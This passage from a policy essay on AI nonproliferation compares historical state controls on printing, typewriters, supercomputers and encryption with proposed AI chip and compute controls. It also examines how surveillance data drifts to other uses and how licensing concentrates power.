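| Only a few known companies could train a dangerous model, and they would obey an order to stop | 1. Developer licensing | Officials know whom to check and can act before a release |
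| Unknown customers could rent enough chips to train one | 2. Compute reporting | Cloud companies have records of customers that a licensing office has never heard of |
| Buyers under an export ban could train one on smuggled chips | 3. Chip tracking | Cloud records do not cover chips that the buyer owns |
| States or companies could secretly train one on chips at declared sites | 4. Datacenter inspection | A chip's location does not show what it is computing |
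| A developer has trained a dangerous model, but nobody outside has the weights | 4. Datacenter inspection, extended to inference | Other states need evidence that nobody is running or copying it |
| A few undeclared chips will soon be enough to train one | 4, plus the narrow form of 5, monitoring of researchers | Officials cannot find every small cluster, so they have to slow the research |
| Dangerous weights are public and run on about a dozen datacenter chips | None reliably; 3 and 4 would have to cover every small cluster | One missed cluster can run the model |
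| Dangerous weights are public and run on home computers, and one success would be catastrophic | None reliably, including the widest form of 5 | Officials would have to stop almost every attempt among millions of people |
| A dangerous model spreads by itself, or a powerful state builds one and nobody can deter it | None | Penalties do not work on the model, and inspectors cannot enter the state |

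## How did earlier state controls on information technology fare?

A control that suits a threat in theory helps only if officials can enforce it. Four past government attempts to restrict information technology are especially instructive. They targeted printing presses in seventeenth-century England, typewriters and copying machines in communist Europe, fast computers during and after the Cold War, and encryption in the United States.

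### Printing presses in England, 1662 to 1695

Charles II took the English throne in 1660, after civil war and a decade of republican rule. His Secretary of State told the House of Commons that the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press" had helped cause the rebellion. Under the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662*, nobody could print a book until an official had approved the text. Senior judges read law books, the secretaries of state read books on history and politics, and the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London read most of the rest. Licensers could keep a copy of an English text to make sure the printer did not alter it later.

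The Act also restricted printers and their equipment. The number of master printers, not counting those to the king and the universities, was to fall to 20 as older ones died. Each could normally own two presses, or three if he had led the Stationers' Company, the guild of London's book trade, so the 20 could have at most 60 presses. Only four founders could cast type. A carpenter who built a press, a smith who forged its ironwork or a landlord who let a room for printing had to notify the Company first or forfeit £5, half of which went to whoever sued him. Printers gave a bond of £300 not to print anything unlicensed, and searchers could enter a suspected printing house with a constable.

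Parliament even regulated unemployment among printers, because it believed men without work did much of the secret printing. A master with no journeyman had to hire one who asked for a job, and a journeyman who turned down a job faced at least three months in prison. The hiring requirement resembles the later payments to former Soviet weapons scientists.

Roger L'Estrange, who became Surveyor of the Press in 1663, led much of the enforcement. In 1664 the government hanged, drew and quartered the printer John Twyn for treason after L'Estrange caught him printing a book that justified rebellion. Illegal printing still continued. Reutcke (2020) argues in *‘Very Knaves Besides’* that the Company, L'Estrange and the Bishop of London each used the Act for their own purposes, and that printers of illegal Catholic books were at times informally tolerated. The Victorian publisher Charles Knight, quoted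 in Jot101's *Charles Knight on book statistics, 1471* (2024), wrote that the limit on the number of printers soon fell into disuse.

The system cost readers money too, because the Act protected the Company's exclusive rights to many titles. The philosopher John Locke complained that the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers" had a monopoly on classical authors and charged "excessive rates" for badly printed editions (quoted in Deazley, *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662*, 2008).

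The Act expired unless Parliament renewed it. It lapsed in 1679, returned in 1685 and ended for good in May 1695, after the Commons refused another renewal. The Commons told the Lords that the Act had "in no-wise answered the End for which it was made", but opponents of the Act wrote that verdict and had reason to exaggerate its failure. Their other arguments were mostly about trade, and Deazley concludes that freedom of speech had little to do with the decision. The Commons also pointed out that the courts could still punish the writers of seditious books after publication.

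### Typewriters in Romania and copying machines in the Soviet Union

Nicolae Ceaușescu's government in Romania also tried to control writing by regulating typewriters. A decree that took effect on 28 April 1983 required people to register theirs with the police. The stated purpose, according to Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter*, was to stop troublemakers from typing anti-communist leaflets. Associated Press' *From typewriters registered with police to smart phones* (2014) recalls that shops did not sell typewriters, and that owners had to register them every year and explain why they needed them.

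The Eighth Hungarian Tribe (1983), an émigré magazine hostile to Ceaușescu, reported that the Romanian police also "fingerprinted" each typewriter. The letters of a mechanical typewriter wear unevenly, so investigators who keep a sample of its type can match a leaflet to the machine and then find the owner's name in the register.

Romania's typewriter register did not stop everyone. In 1983 the engineer Radu Filipescu printed thousands of leaflets and distributed them in Bucharest, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. But samizdat, the uncensored writing that people in communist countries copied and passed on, remained weaker in Romania than elsewhere. Radio Romania International's *The Underground Press in Communist Romania* attributes this to the country's political police, which it calls the most repressive in the communist world. The register was only one of the police's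 tools, so nobody can say how much it weakened samizdat.

The Soviet Union concentrated on copying machines, which belonged to state institutions that kept them in locked rooms and recorded who used them. Dissidents mostly avoided the machines by typing through several layers of carbon paper and asking readers to retype the text. If every recipient made five copies, the third round of typing would produce 125. The *Chronicle of Current Events*, a typed bulletin on human rights abuses, circulated this way from 1968 into the early 1980s, although the KGB repeatedly arrested its editors.

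The Soviet authorities dropped their controls on photocopiers in 1989, during Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, and Romania's register ended with Ceaușescu's overthrow that December. In both countries, politics changed before technology made the controls useless, so it is hard to tell how long a stable dictatorship could have maintained them.

### Fast computers, from CoCom to 190,000 MTOPS

The United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee (CoCom) in 1949 to keep useful technology from the Soviet bloc. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, write that CoCom had a shared list of restricted goods and could stop a member from exporting them. Supercomputers were easy to control at first, because only a few existed and American firms made almost all of them. After Japan became the other major producer, the United States and Japan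 agreed in 1984 to coordinate their sales.

When the Soviet bloc collapsed, its technology turned out to be far behind the West's, which McLoughlin and Fergusson count as evidence of CoCom's impact. The embargo probably contributed, but central planning also held back Soviet industry, and the two effects are hard to separate without a comparable country that faced no embargo.

CoCom dissolved in 1994, when its members could no longer agree on which countries to restrict. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has no veto, so one member can sell a computer that another has refused to sell. The United States kept its own limits and required a licence to export any computer above them. The limits were measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996 the limit depended on the destination, and the table shows the limit for "Tier 3", a group that included China, Russia,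 India and Pakistan. The 1992 and 1994 figures are general limits from before the tiers existed.

| Date of the change | Limit for civilian buyers, in MTOPS | Limit for military buyers, in MTOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | 2,000, then 6,500 from early 2000 |
| August 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
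| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) cited "continuing technological advancement in the computer industry" as the reason for the October 2000 increase. Three months later the Bureau tripled the limit. In 2002 a single Itanium processor was rated at 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 processors reached the new limit of 190,000. By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the 1992 limit.

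A computer's military value did not fall as the limit rose. Engineers had designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter aircraft, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. From 1994, a machine that fast was below the limit. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Clinton administration had based its increases on which computers were available, not on an assessment of what a hostile state could do with them.

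Some restricted machines reached weapons laboratories anyway. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for the nuclear weapons centre at Sarov and agreed to move them to a civilian site only after two years of negotiations. In 1997 a distributor in Hong Kong allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute without a licence, and the computer went back to the United States that year. American officials could not check how buyers in China used their computers until 1998, when China first allowed visits. By January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some for computers that were by then too slow to be worth controlling.

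Buyers could also link permitted machines into a cluster, which undermined any limit on single computers. A congressional committee reported in 1999 that Chinese users were doing this. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) cites the growth of such clusters and the flaws of the MTOPS measure as reasons for the review that led to a new formula. The limit changed from 190,000 MTOPS to 0.75 "weighted teraflops".

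The computer industry complained that the controls cost it foreign sales. By 2004 the direct cost was small. Companies applied that year for licences to send $35 million of computer equipment, technology and software to China, while the United States exported $780 million of computers and components there. But by then the limit was so high that few sales needed a licence.

U.S. export controls on computers never formally ended. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he wanted to abolish them because no meaningful standard was left, but an earlier law required him to keep them. They continued to cover only the fastest machines, and in 2022 the United States took a similar approach to AI chips.

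### Encryption, from the munitions list to the Bernstein case

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the Cold War, it came mainly in machines for armies, diplomats and banks. American law treated these machines as munitions and required a licence to export them, because the government wanted to remain able to read foreign messages. Then encryption became software that anyone could copy and that a good programmer could write from a published description.

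In the early 1990s, companies could easily export ordinary software only if its encryption keys were 40 bits or shorter. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez searched them using about 120 computers and found the right one in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken him 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) times as long.

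Stronger encryption left the United States despite export controls. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but never charged him. His supporters later exported a new version legally by printing its source code in a book, since the rules did not cover printed text. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

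The Clinton administration meanwhile tried a technical compromise. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed for telephones. It worked as follows:

1. Each chip contained its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy.
2. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data that identified it and contained the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key.
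3. Police with legal authority to tap the call could obtain both halves, combine them and decrypt the conversation.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found in 1994 that users of the Clipper chip could fake the block of data that let police decrypt their calls. The receiving chip accepted any block that passed a 16-bit check, and a random block had a one in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could therefore keep trying random blocks until one worked, then make an encrypted call that the police could not decrypt. Use of the chip was voluntary, few people outside the government wanted it, and the government had dropped the plan by 1996. Clipper is the nearest precedent for building government controls into AI chips. It failed partly because buyers could choose encryption without a back door, whereas buyers of the best AI chips have far fewer alternatives.

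The legal challenge came from Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that a federal judge found the encryption rules unconstitutional in August 1997 and that an appeals court upheld her decision in May 1999. England had abandoned prepublication licensing in 1695, but Judge Fletcher wrote for the appeals court that the US rules amounted to "a prepublication licensing scheme that burdens scientific expression".

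The court withdrew this ruling in September 1999 so that more judges could rehear the case, although people often credit it with ending the controls. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, as IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* recounts. From January 2000, Americans could publish encryption source code without a licence, and companies could export most products with keys of any length after a single review. Business pressure probably mattered as much as the lawsuit, because online shopping required strong encryption and foreign companies were already selling it.

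Some of the damage outlasted the controls. American companies had built deliberately weak encryption into the export versions of their software, and many websites kept supporting it. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick some modern browsers into using this encryption, which by then was easy to break.

### How AI chips compare

| Technology | Who could make it | Cost of the device | Was knowledge enough to copy it? | What the state wanted to stop | How long the controls lasted |
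|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing presses | Carpenters, smiths and type founders | A workshop's equipment | No | Speech | 27 years, in two periods |
| Typewriters and copiers | Factories | Low for typewriters, high for copiers | No, but people could copy texts by hand | Speech | Under 7 years in Romania, decades in the Soviet Union |
| Fast computers | A few firms at first, many later | Millions of dollars at first, thousands later | No | Weapons development | Since 1949, with ever higher limits |
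| Encryption software | Any good programmer | Almost nothing | Yes | Secret communication by foreigners | About ten years after it became widely available |
| Advanced AI chips | Very few factories | About $30,000 | No | Dangerous AI and military use | Since 2022 |

Controls lasted longest where there were few devices and officials knew who made them. Encryption is the clearest example. Licensing was manageable while governments and banks bought encryption machines, but the same system broke down within about a decade once people could copy programs. Soviet copier controls also lasted for decades, because the state owned the machines. But the fact that a control lasted does not prove that it worked, since illegal books kept appearing during the years the 1662 Act was in force.

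The controls harmed liberty most where the state wanted to suppress expression. Romanians had to justify owning a typewriter, and English Catholics could not legally print their own religious books. The limits on computers inconvenienced exporters but took little freedom from ordinary people. Encryption controls fell between the two, because they had a security purpose but also covered publication, and so restricted a mathematician who wanted to share his work.

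AI chips most closely resemble the supercomputers of CoCom's time. They are expensive and, unlike programs, cannot be reproduced from a description. Production is even more concentrated than it was for printing presses, which carpenters could build. But officials have to trace millions of AI chips, while CoCom's members had to watch only a handful of supercomputers.

Chip limits could also be raised repeatedly, as the MTOPS thresholds were, because companies will press governments to loosen them as ordinary hardware improves. The computer used to design the F-22 was as useful to a weapons designer in 2002 as when it was new, but a given AI chip becomes more useful every year as training methods improve. Regulators will therefore have safety reasons to lower the limits even as companies press to raise them.

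Cheap consumer chips seem more like typewriters. A register of gaming computers would work less well than Romania's typewriter register in one respect, because a model's weights do not normally show which chips trained it, whereas a leaflet carries traces of its typewriter.

Model weights and training methods have more in common with encryption software. Copying them costs almost nothing, and a government that tried to require a license to publish them could expect a lawsuit like Bernstein's. A court might rule differently on weights, because the appeals court in Bernstein's case relied on programmers' practice of reading source code to exchange ideas, and nobody reads billions of weights that way. Research papers are plainly speech, so the draft treaty's ban on publishing certain AI research would resemble the 1662 Act more than CoCom, even though the ban is meant to prevent a catastrophe.

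### What four cases cannot show

Four cases are too few to separate one cause from another. The governments behind the two sets of controls aimed most directly at speech also punished their critics harshly, so the type of government may have damaged liberty as much as the purpose of the rules did. The cases are also not a random sample, because people remember controls that led to scandals, lawsuits or smuggling, and historians may have overlooked controls that worked without incident.

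These governments could all survive some failures. Charles II kept his throne even though Catholic books circulated, and the United States was still secure after 16 computers reached Sarov. A regime to control a model that could kill millions might have to stop at least 99% of attempts, and none of these examples shows that a government can achieve that rate with a device that many people own.

It is also unclear how long these controls delayed the spread of technology. CoCom may have set Soviet computing back by two years or by ten, and nobody has a reliable way to tell. The length of the delay matters for AI because even chip controls that some buyers evade would be valuable if they gave defenders several more years to prepare, but would be hard to justify if they gave them only a few months.

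## Does monitoring built for one purpose stay within it?

The Romanian police used their typewriter register for its announced purpose, to catch people who typed leaflets. Other governments have collected information for one purpose and used it for another. An AI nonproliferation regime would create files on developers, cloud customers, chip owners and perhaps researchers, and other agencies could find uses for nearly all of those files.

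Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative" change in what a data system is meant to do, which leaves the change open to dispute. The system starts doing a different kind of work from what people accepted it for, so quietly that nobody has a chance to object first. Keeping a cloud company's customer records for six years instead of five barely changes the system, but the records gain a new function if tax inspectors begin searching them for undeclared income.

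Legislators can also add a purpose openly. In 2024 the US Congress renewed Section 702, a foreign surveillance law, and added the international drug trade to the subjects agencies may collect information about. Anyone could read the bill and oppose it, so this was not function creep in Koops' sense. Audits that can catch officials who go beyond the law can't stop a legislature from changing it.

According to a critical reply to Koops published by the AI Now Institute, such systems normally expand beyond their original purpose because they are easy to adapt, and people are wrong to treat this function creep as an exception. If that is right, the drafters of an AI regime should assume from the start that other agencies will ask for its data.

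### Data that the police can already demand

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020. The phone app, and later a small token, recorded which other users had been nearby so that health officials could warn people exposed to COVID-19. To encourage people to join, the authorities stressed that they would use the data only for contact tracing, as the South China Morning Post reported. In May 2020 the police asked for data in a murder case.

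Singapore's police could obtain data from TraceTogether, the country's contact-tracing programme, under an existing power. K Shanmugam, the law and home affairs minister, told parliament that police may obtain any information in a person's possession unless another written law excludes it (The Online Citizen, 2021), and no law excluded TraceTogether data. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the programme, said he noticed this only in October, five months after the police requested the data (Techgoondu, 2021).

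In January 2021, the public learned that police in Singapore could obtain contact-tracing data for criminal investigations. BloombergQuint's *Singapore Used Contact Tracing Data in Case Involving Murder* reports that the government replaced the privacy statement's promise to use the data only for contact tracing with a notice that police could obtain it. Within days, the government admitted its error and promised a new law (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions*, 2021). Parliament passed the law on 2 February. It limited police use of the data to seven kinds of serious crime, including murder and terrorism, according to a press report reposted on the blog Under the Angsana Tree (2021).

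Shanmugam asked members of parliament to imagine how a murder victim's family would react if the police chose not to look at relevant data. This is a strong argument, which makes it hard to limit to one crime. Someone who accepts it for murder has to explain why it does not also apply to kidnapping or serious assault.

### Searches that cost almost nothing

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, enacted in 2008, lets American intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from telephone and internet companies without a separate court order for each person. The agencies may not target Americans, but they also receive whatever Americans write to those foreigners. The FBI can search its share of the collection for an American's name, email address or phone number if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. Until 2024 it could also search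 for evidence of ordinary crimes.

According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), auditors found few problems in the first years but more and more improper searches from about 2016. In 2020 and 2021, FBI staff searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and members of Congress. The staff had no specific facts suggesting that these searches would find what the law allowed them to look for.

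Many improper searches took no extra effort because the FBI's systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out. Some staff therefore did not know they were searching it. Witnesses told the Inspector General that the FBI had chosen this default to reduce the chance of missing a threat. A "batch job" tool also let one person search for thousands of names with a single justification.

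The Record reports that the FBI counted 2,964,643 searches for information on Americans in 2021. This total overstates the number of Americans involved because if one name in a batch of 50 belongs to an American, the FBI counts all 50 (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2026).

The FBI made searching harder in 2021 and 2022, and Congress wrote many of the changes into law in 2024. Staff now have to choose to include the data, write down a reason and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. The yearly number of searches fell to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025.

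### Approval from people who benefit

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 set rules for secret surveillance by the police, the intelligence agencies and many other public bodies. Local councils could use some of the Act's powers to prevent or detect crime, and their own senior officers could approve the surveillance.

In early 2008, Poole Borough Council secretly watched Jenny Paton, her partner and their three children for about three weeks to check whether they lived in the catchment area of a popular school. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled in 2010 that the surveillance was unlawful, partly because it was out of proportion to the suspected offence. The campaign group Big Brother Watch counted 8,575 operations by 372 councils over two years, some of them against people who let their dogs foul the pavement. Since November 2012, councils in England and Wales have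 needed a magistrate's approval for such surveillance, and they may usually follow people only to investigate offences that carry at least six months in prison.

American police departments have a similar incentive to share licence-plate readers, cameras that record where and when cars pass. Most towns bought them to find stolen cars and missing people. A department that joins the national network of Flock Safety, a leading supplier, opens its cameras to other departments and can search theirs in return. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had run for federal agencies or with a possible immigration purpose. An officer could run such a search in a few seconds, and the immigration service did not need its own contract with Flock.

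Illinois banned the use of its license plate data for immigration enforcement from 2024. In August 2025, the state announced that an audit had found Flock giving US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois cameras, and Flock paused its pilot projects with federal agencies. In October 2025, University of Washington researchers reported that at least eight police forces in Washington State had shared their cameras directly with the Border Patrol. In February 2026, Mountain View in California switched off its cameras after police discovered that outside agencies, some of them federal, had searched the data without the city's permission.

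### Access that intruders can use

A 1994 law requires American telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can listen to calls. In 2024 investigators discovered that a hacking group called Salt Typhoon, which the United States links to the Chinese government, had broken into several of these companies. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency confirmed in November that the hackers had stolen call records, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that police had requested under court orders. The White House later said nine companies were affected.

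This was espionage, so it falls outside Koops' definition. But the hackers benefited from work that companies had already done for the police. China could use information about American wiretaps to learn which of its agents the FBI suspects. In January 2025 the US telecommunications regulator ruled that the 1994 law also obliged companies to secure their networks against intruders, but it withdrew the ruling that November.

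### An Australian limit that held

Australia introduced a contact-tracing app, COVIDSafe, in April 2020. The next month its parliament made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to use the app's data for almost anything except contact tracing. The ban overrode other laws, including the ones police normally use to obtain evidence. Intelligence agencies picked up some of the data by accident while intercepting other communications, but their watchdog found no sign that they had decrypted or used it. The government shut the app down in 2022 and deleted the data.

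Events in the state of Western Australia show what might have happened without the ban. The state had a separate system, SafeWA, in which people scanned a code when they entered a shop or restaurant. No law kept the police from using the data, and they obtained it for two serious investigations, including one into the murder of a motorcycle gang leader. The state passed its own ban in June 2021, after the police had refused to stop voluntarily.

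The comparison is imperfect because COVIDSafe worked badly and existed for little more than two years. It identified very few contacts that health officials had not already found, so its data may have been of little use to the police. But both systems held information about people's movements during the same epidemic, and the police used the one whose data they could legally demand.

### Who would want an AI regime's records?

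No AI regime has existed long enough to show whether its records would be used only for their original purpose. The table is therefore an inference from the cases in Singapore, Australia, Britain and the United States.

| Level and record | Who else might want it | What they might use it for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Register of developers, with safety and training plans | Competition authorities, armed forces, trade officials | Evidence for antitrust cases, finding companies to recruit for military work, helping domestic firms |
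| 2. Cloud customer files | Tax inspectors, fraud and sanctions investigators | Finding hidden income, the real owners of companies and banned customers |
| 3. Chip register and locations | Tax inspectors, creditors, foreign militaries | Valuing assets, seizing them for debt, choosing targets |
| 4. Workload records from datacenters | Police, intelligence agencies, copyright holders | Reading what users asked a model, finding protected works in training data |
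| 5. Files on researchers | Immigration and counter-intelligence officials, political leaders | Deciding on visas, looking for spies, putting pressure on critics |

Cloud customer files are probably the easiest to reuse. Companies already hold them, and a tax inspector can use a name, an owner and a payment record as easily as an AI regulator can. The police may not need a new law to get these files, as with TraceTogether data. Pings from chips are less useful to others because they give only an approximate region. The accompanying register reveals more because it lists owners and addresses. A thief could use it to find a university building that contains $500,000 worth of chips.

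Detectives would be most tempted by workload records if these included what people type. Suppose inspectors keep a popular AI service's conversations for 90 days to check for forbidden uses. After a poisoning, detectives would want to know who had recently asked about the poison. Few people would object to that search, but once the data and the search tool existed, the next search would take almost no effort. Detectives would have much less to ask for if the checks recorded only power use or network traffic.

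Files on researchers would cover far fewer people but hold more detail on each. Many AI researchers work outside their home countries, so notes on their travel, jobs and interviews would interest immigration officials. A researcher who expected this might refuse interviews or avoid reporting an accidental discovery, and the regime would lose information it needs. Gerald Giam, an opposition politician in Singapore, made a similar argument about TraceTogether: people who suspect a second use are less likely to take part. A chip register could have the same problem, because even an honest university might hesitate to register its chips if it thought the tax office was reading the entries, while smugglers would not register under any rules.

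The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is especially vulnerable to having its monitoring used for other purposes, because the American and Chinese governments would both receive the inspection data unfiltered. The officials who approve the checks would have a reason to ask for more data than they need to detect banned training runs, since their own intelligence agencies could use the rest.

### Which safeguards have worked?

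Collecting less data limits the damage even when officials break the rules. The FBI receives data on only about 3% of the people targeted under Section 702, those connected with its own national security investigations, so its millions of searches covered only a small part of the collection. An AI regime could apply the same principle by checking whether a customer has passed a compute threshold without asking what the customer was computing. The joint datacenter that Harack and colleagues propose would go further by reporting only whether an operator had complied.

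Laws that forbid other uses of monitoring data have a good record when they override the general powers of the police. Australia's law overrode those powers before anyone requested data. Singapore's law came later and was weaker, because it still allowed use for serious crimes. Even so, the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* (2022) says the police had made no request since the 2020 murder case. The Illinois ban on sharing license plate data failed until someone checked the company's systems. A ban in an AI law would therefore have to name the police and intelligence powers it overrides and assign someone to look for violations.

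The FBI's history also shows how much the form of a ban matters. In 2018 Congress told the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of some searches aimed only at ordinary crime. In 2021 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews the FBI's search rules, noted that the FBI had never asked for one, although the Justice Department had reported several violations, according to the Department's Office of the Inspector General. In 2024 Congress banned such searches, except to prevent serious harm or to meet legal duties such as giving evidence to defendants, and required the Justice Department to audit every search for an American. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), a staff report from a federal watchdog, says no violations of the new ban have been reported. The audits probably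 helped, since the earlier rule had relied on FBI staff to recognise when they needed a court order.

The evidence on keeping data in separate hands is mixed. The FBI stopped many accidental searches of Section 702 data by removing it from a tool that searched many databases at once and requiring staff to opt in to searching it elsewhere. But Flock's network made licence-plate data belonging to hundreds of police departments searchable almost as one database. Salt Typhoon entered wiretap systems that belonged to telephone companies, not the government. Leaving customer files with cloud companies might stop an official from browsing them, but it would also give hackers many places to attack.

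Deleting data prevents its later use only if nobody has copied it. Singapore eventually deleted TraceTogether's data but kept the data from the murder case. Flock normally deletes license plate records after 30 days, which keeps long histories from building up but still lets an immigration officer find a car that passed yesterday. Inspectors could delete most workload records soon after checking them, but officials need a chip's register entry for as long as the chip works, and the chip's history may help them trace smugglers.

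Section 702 also has an expiry date, so Congress has to debate it every few years. Congress renewed the law unchanged in 2012, then added limits on searches when it renewed the law in 2018 and 2024. The 2024 renewal also widened the range of companies that have to help with collection.

Section 702 expired in June 2026, after the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up a House bill to renew it. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, collection continued because existing court orders allow it until 17 March 2027, and the Director of National Intelligence told Congress that the lapse had not substantially reduced it. If supporters of an AI regime want its powers to end on a set date, they would have to make its orders and stored data expire too.

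Independent audits have the strongest evidence behind them, although they work slowly. The Inspector General concluded that oversight exposed the FBI's violations and led to reforms. Auditors saw the trend in 2016, but serious violations continued into 2021. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that 98.5% of the FBI's searches for Americans between April and November 2024 followed the rules. If the rate was the same in 2025, about 110 of that year's 7,413 searches broke the rules.

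Auditors can count only the searches a system records. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits, says that in August 2024 Justice Department overseers learned of an FBI "filtering" tool whose searches for Americans nobody counted or tracked. The Oversight Board's staff thought the privacy risk was probably minimal, because the filtered results mostly overlapped with those of the user's earlier search. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion article from October 2026, says an unpublished court ruling criticised the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency for using such filters. Until the ruling is public, outsiders cannot tell which account is more accurate.

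Audit offices can also weaken after attention moves elsewhere. The FBI created one in 2020, but the Inspector General found that it consistently had more than a dozen vacant posts. In March 2025 its staff learned that the office would become part of another division and that its head's position would be eliminated. Auditors for an AI inspectorate might be even harder to recruit, given what AI companies pay their engineers.

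Strict safeguards can make officials search too little. Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses worried that staff had stopped running useful searches because of paperwork and fear of being punished for mistakes. The total of fewer than 7,500 searches a year may reflect restraint, missed threats or both, and nobody has measured how much of each. An AI regulator would face the same conflict between strict safeguards and adequate searching, with more at stake if its task were to stop 99% of attempts to build a dangerous model. It could reduce the conflict by letting staff search freely for signs of large training runs, since those searches need not identify anyone, and requiring approval only when staff want a person's name.

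## Who gains power at each level?

Whoever decides which models companies may train and which buyers receive chips has a great deal of power, even if limits on stored data restrict what officials can learn about people. A nonproliferation regime can concentrate that power in three ways. A few companies may gain market power because customers have no other supplier. Officials may gain discretion over whom to approve, investigate or ignore. Some states may gain control over others by withholding chips or permission to train.

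The entries in the table are inferences from how each level works.

| Level | Companies that gain | Discretion that officials gain | States that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developer licensing | Large developers that can afford to comply and to wait | Refusing, delaying or withdrawing permission | Those with markets that foreign developers need |
| 2. Compute reporting | Large cloud companies, which can pay for customer checks | Choosing which customers to investigate | Those where the main cloud companies have their headquarters |
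| 3. Chip tracking | The dominant chipmaker, which can cut off buyers | Granting export licences, blacklisting companies | Those that host the supply chain |
| 4. Datacenter inspection | Owners of large sites, which smaller users have to rent | Approving or stopping a training run | Members of the governing council |
| 5. Monitoring of people | Employers with permission to do restricted research | Questioning, excluding or prosecuting individuals | Those whose investigators may interview foreign researchers |

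### Does licensing protect the largest companies?

Much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for small and large companies. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues estimated that a company making a high-risk AI product would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system if it had none. A start-up with ten employees would struggle to pay an amount that is negligible for Google.

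The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, provides better evidence, because researchers could measure what happened after it took effect in 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and that the number of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have survived only by misusing personal data, so the loss may not have been all harmful. But the study shows that a rule covering companies of every size can keep newcomers out.

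American banking is the closest parallel to the federal charters that Representative Jayapal proposes for AI companies. Investors founded more than 100 banks a year before the 2008 financial crisis and almost none in the years after it. Regulation became stricter after the crisis, but *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2016) estimated that at least 75% of the decline in new banks would have happened without any new rules, because low interest rates and a weak economy had made banking less profitable.

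Supporters of frontier AI rules reply that high thresholds spare small companies. Under Anthropic's draft bill, for example, a developer has no duties until it earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. The top of the European cost estimate is less than 0.05% of that $1 billion. A newcomer also needs roughly $400 million worth of chips to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, so most start-ups could not reach the frontier even without the paperwork.

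This reply is convincing for registration, disclosure and audits. It is weaker for a licence, because waiting can cost far more than filling in forms. Suppose a company buys those $400 million of chips, expects them to last five years, and then waits six months for permission to train its only model. It loses a tenth of the chips' useful life, worth $40 million, which is about a hundred times the upper estimate for the quality system. A larger rival could use its chips for other work while it waited. A deadline for the licensing office would therefore protect competition more than a discount on fees would. Small companies would need that protection most under Jayapal's framework, which covers every AI company.

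### Who controls the chips and the inspectors?

Chip controls make other countries depend on the state that issues the licences. The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad also introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import without one. The exemption may make enforcement easier, because American courts have jurisdiction over American companies, but it also gives those companies a commercial advantage.

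Buyers may respond to chip controls by looking for other suppliers. CSIS warns that badly designed controls could erode the trust that American dominance of the semiconductor market depends on. If so, overusing the controls will gradually reduce a state's leverage over buyers.

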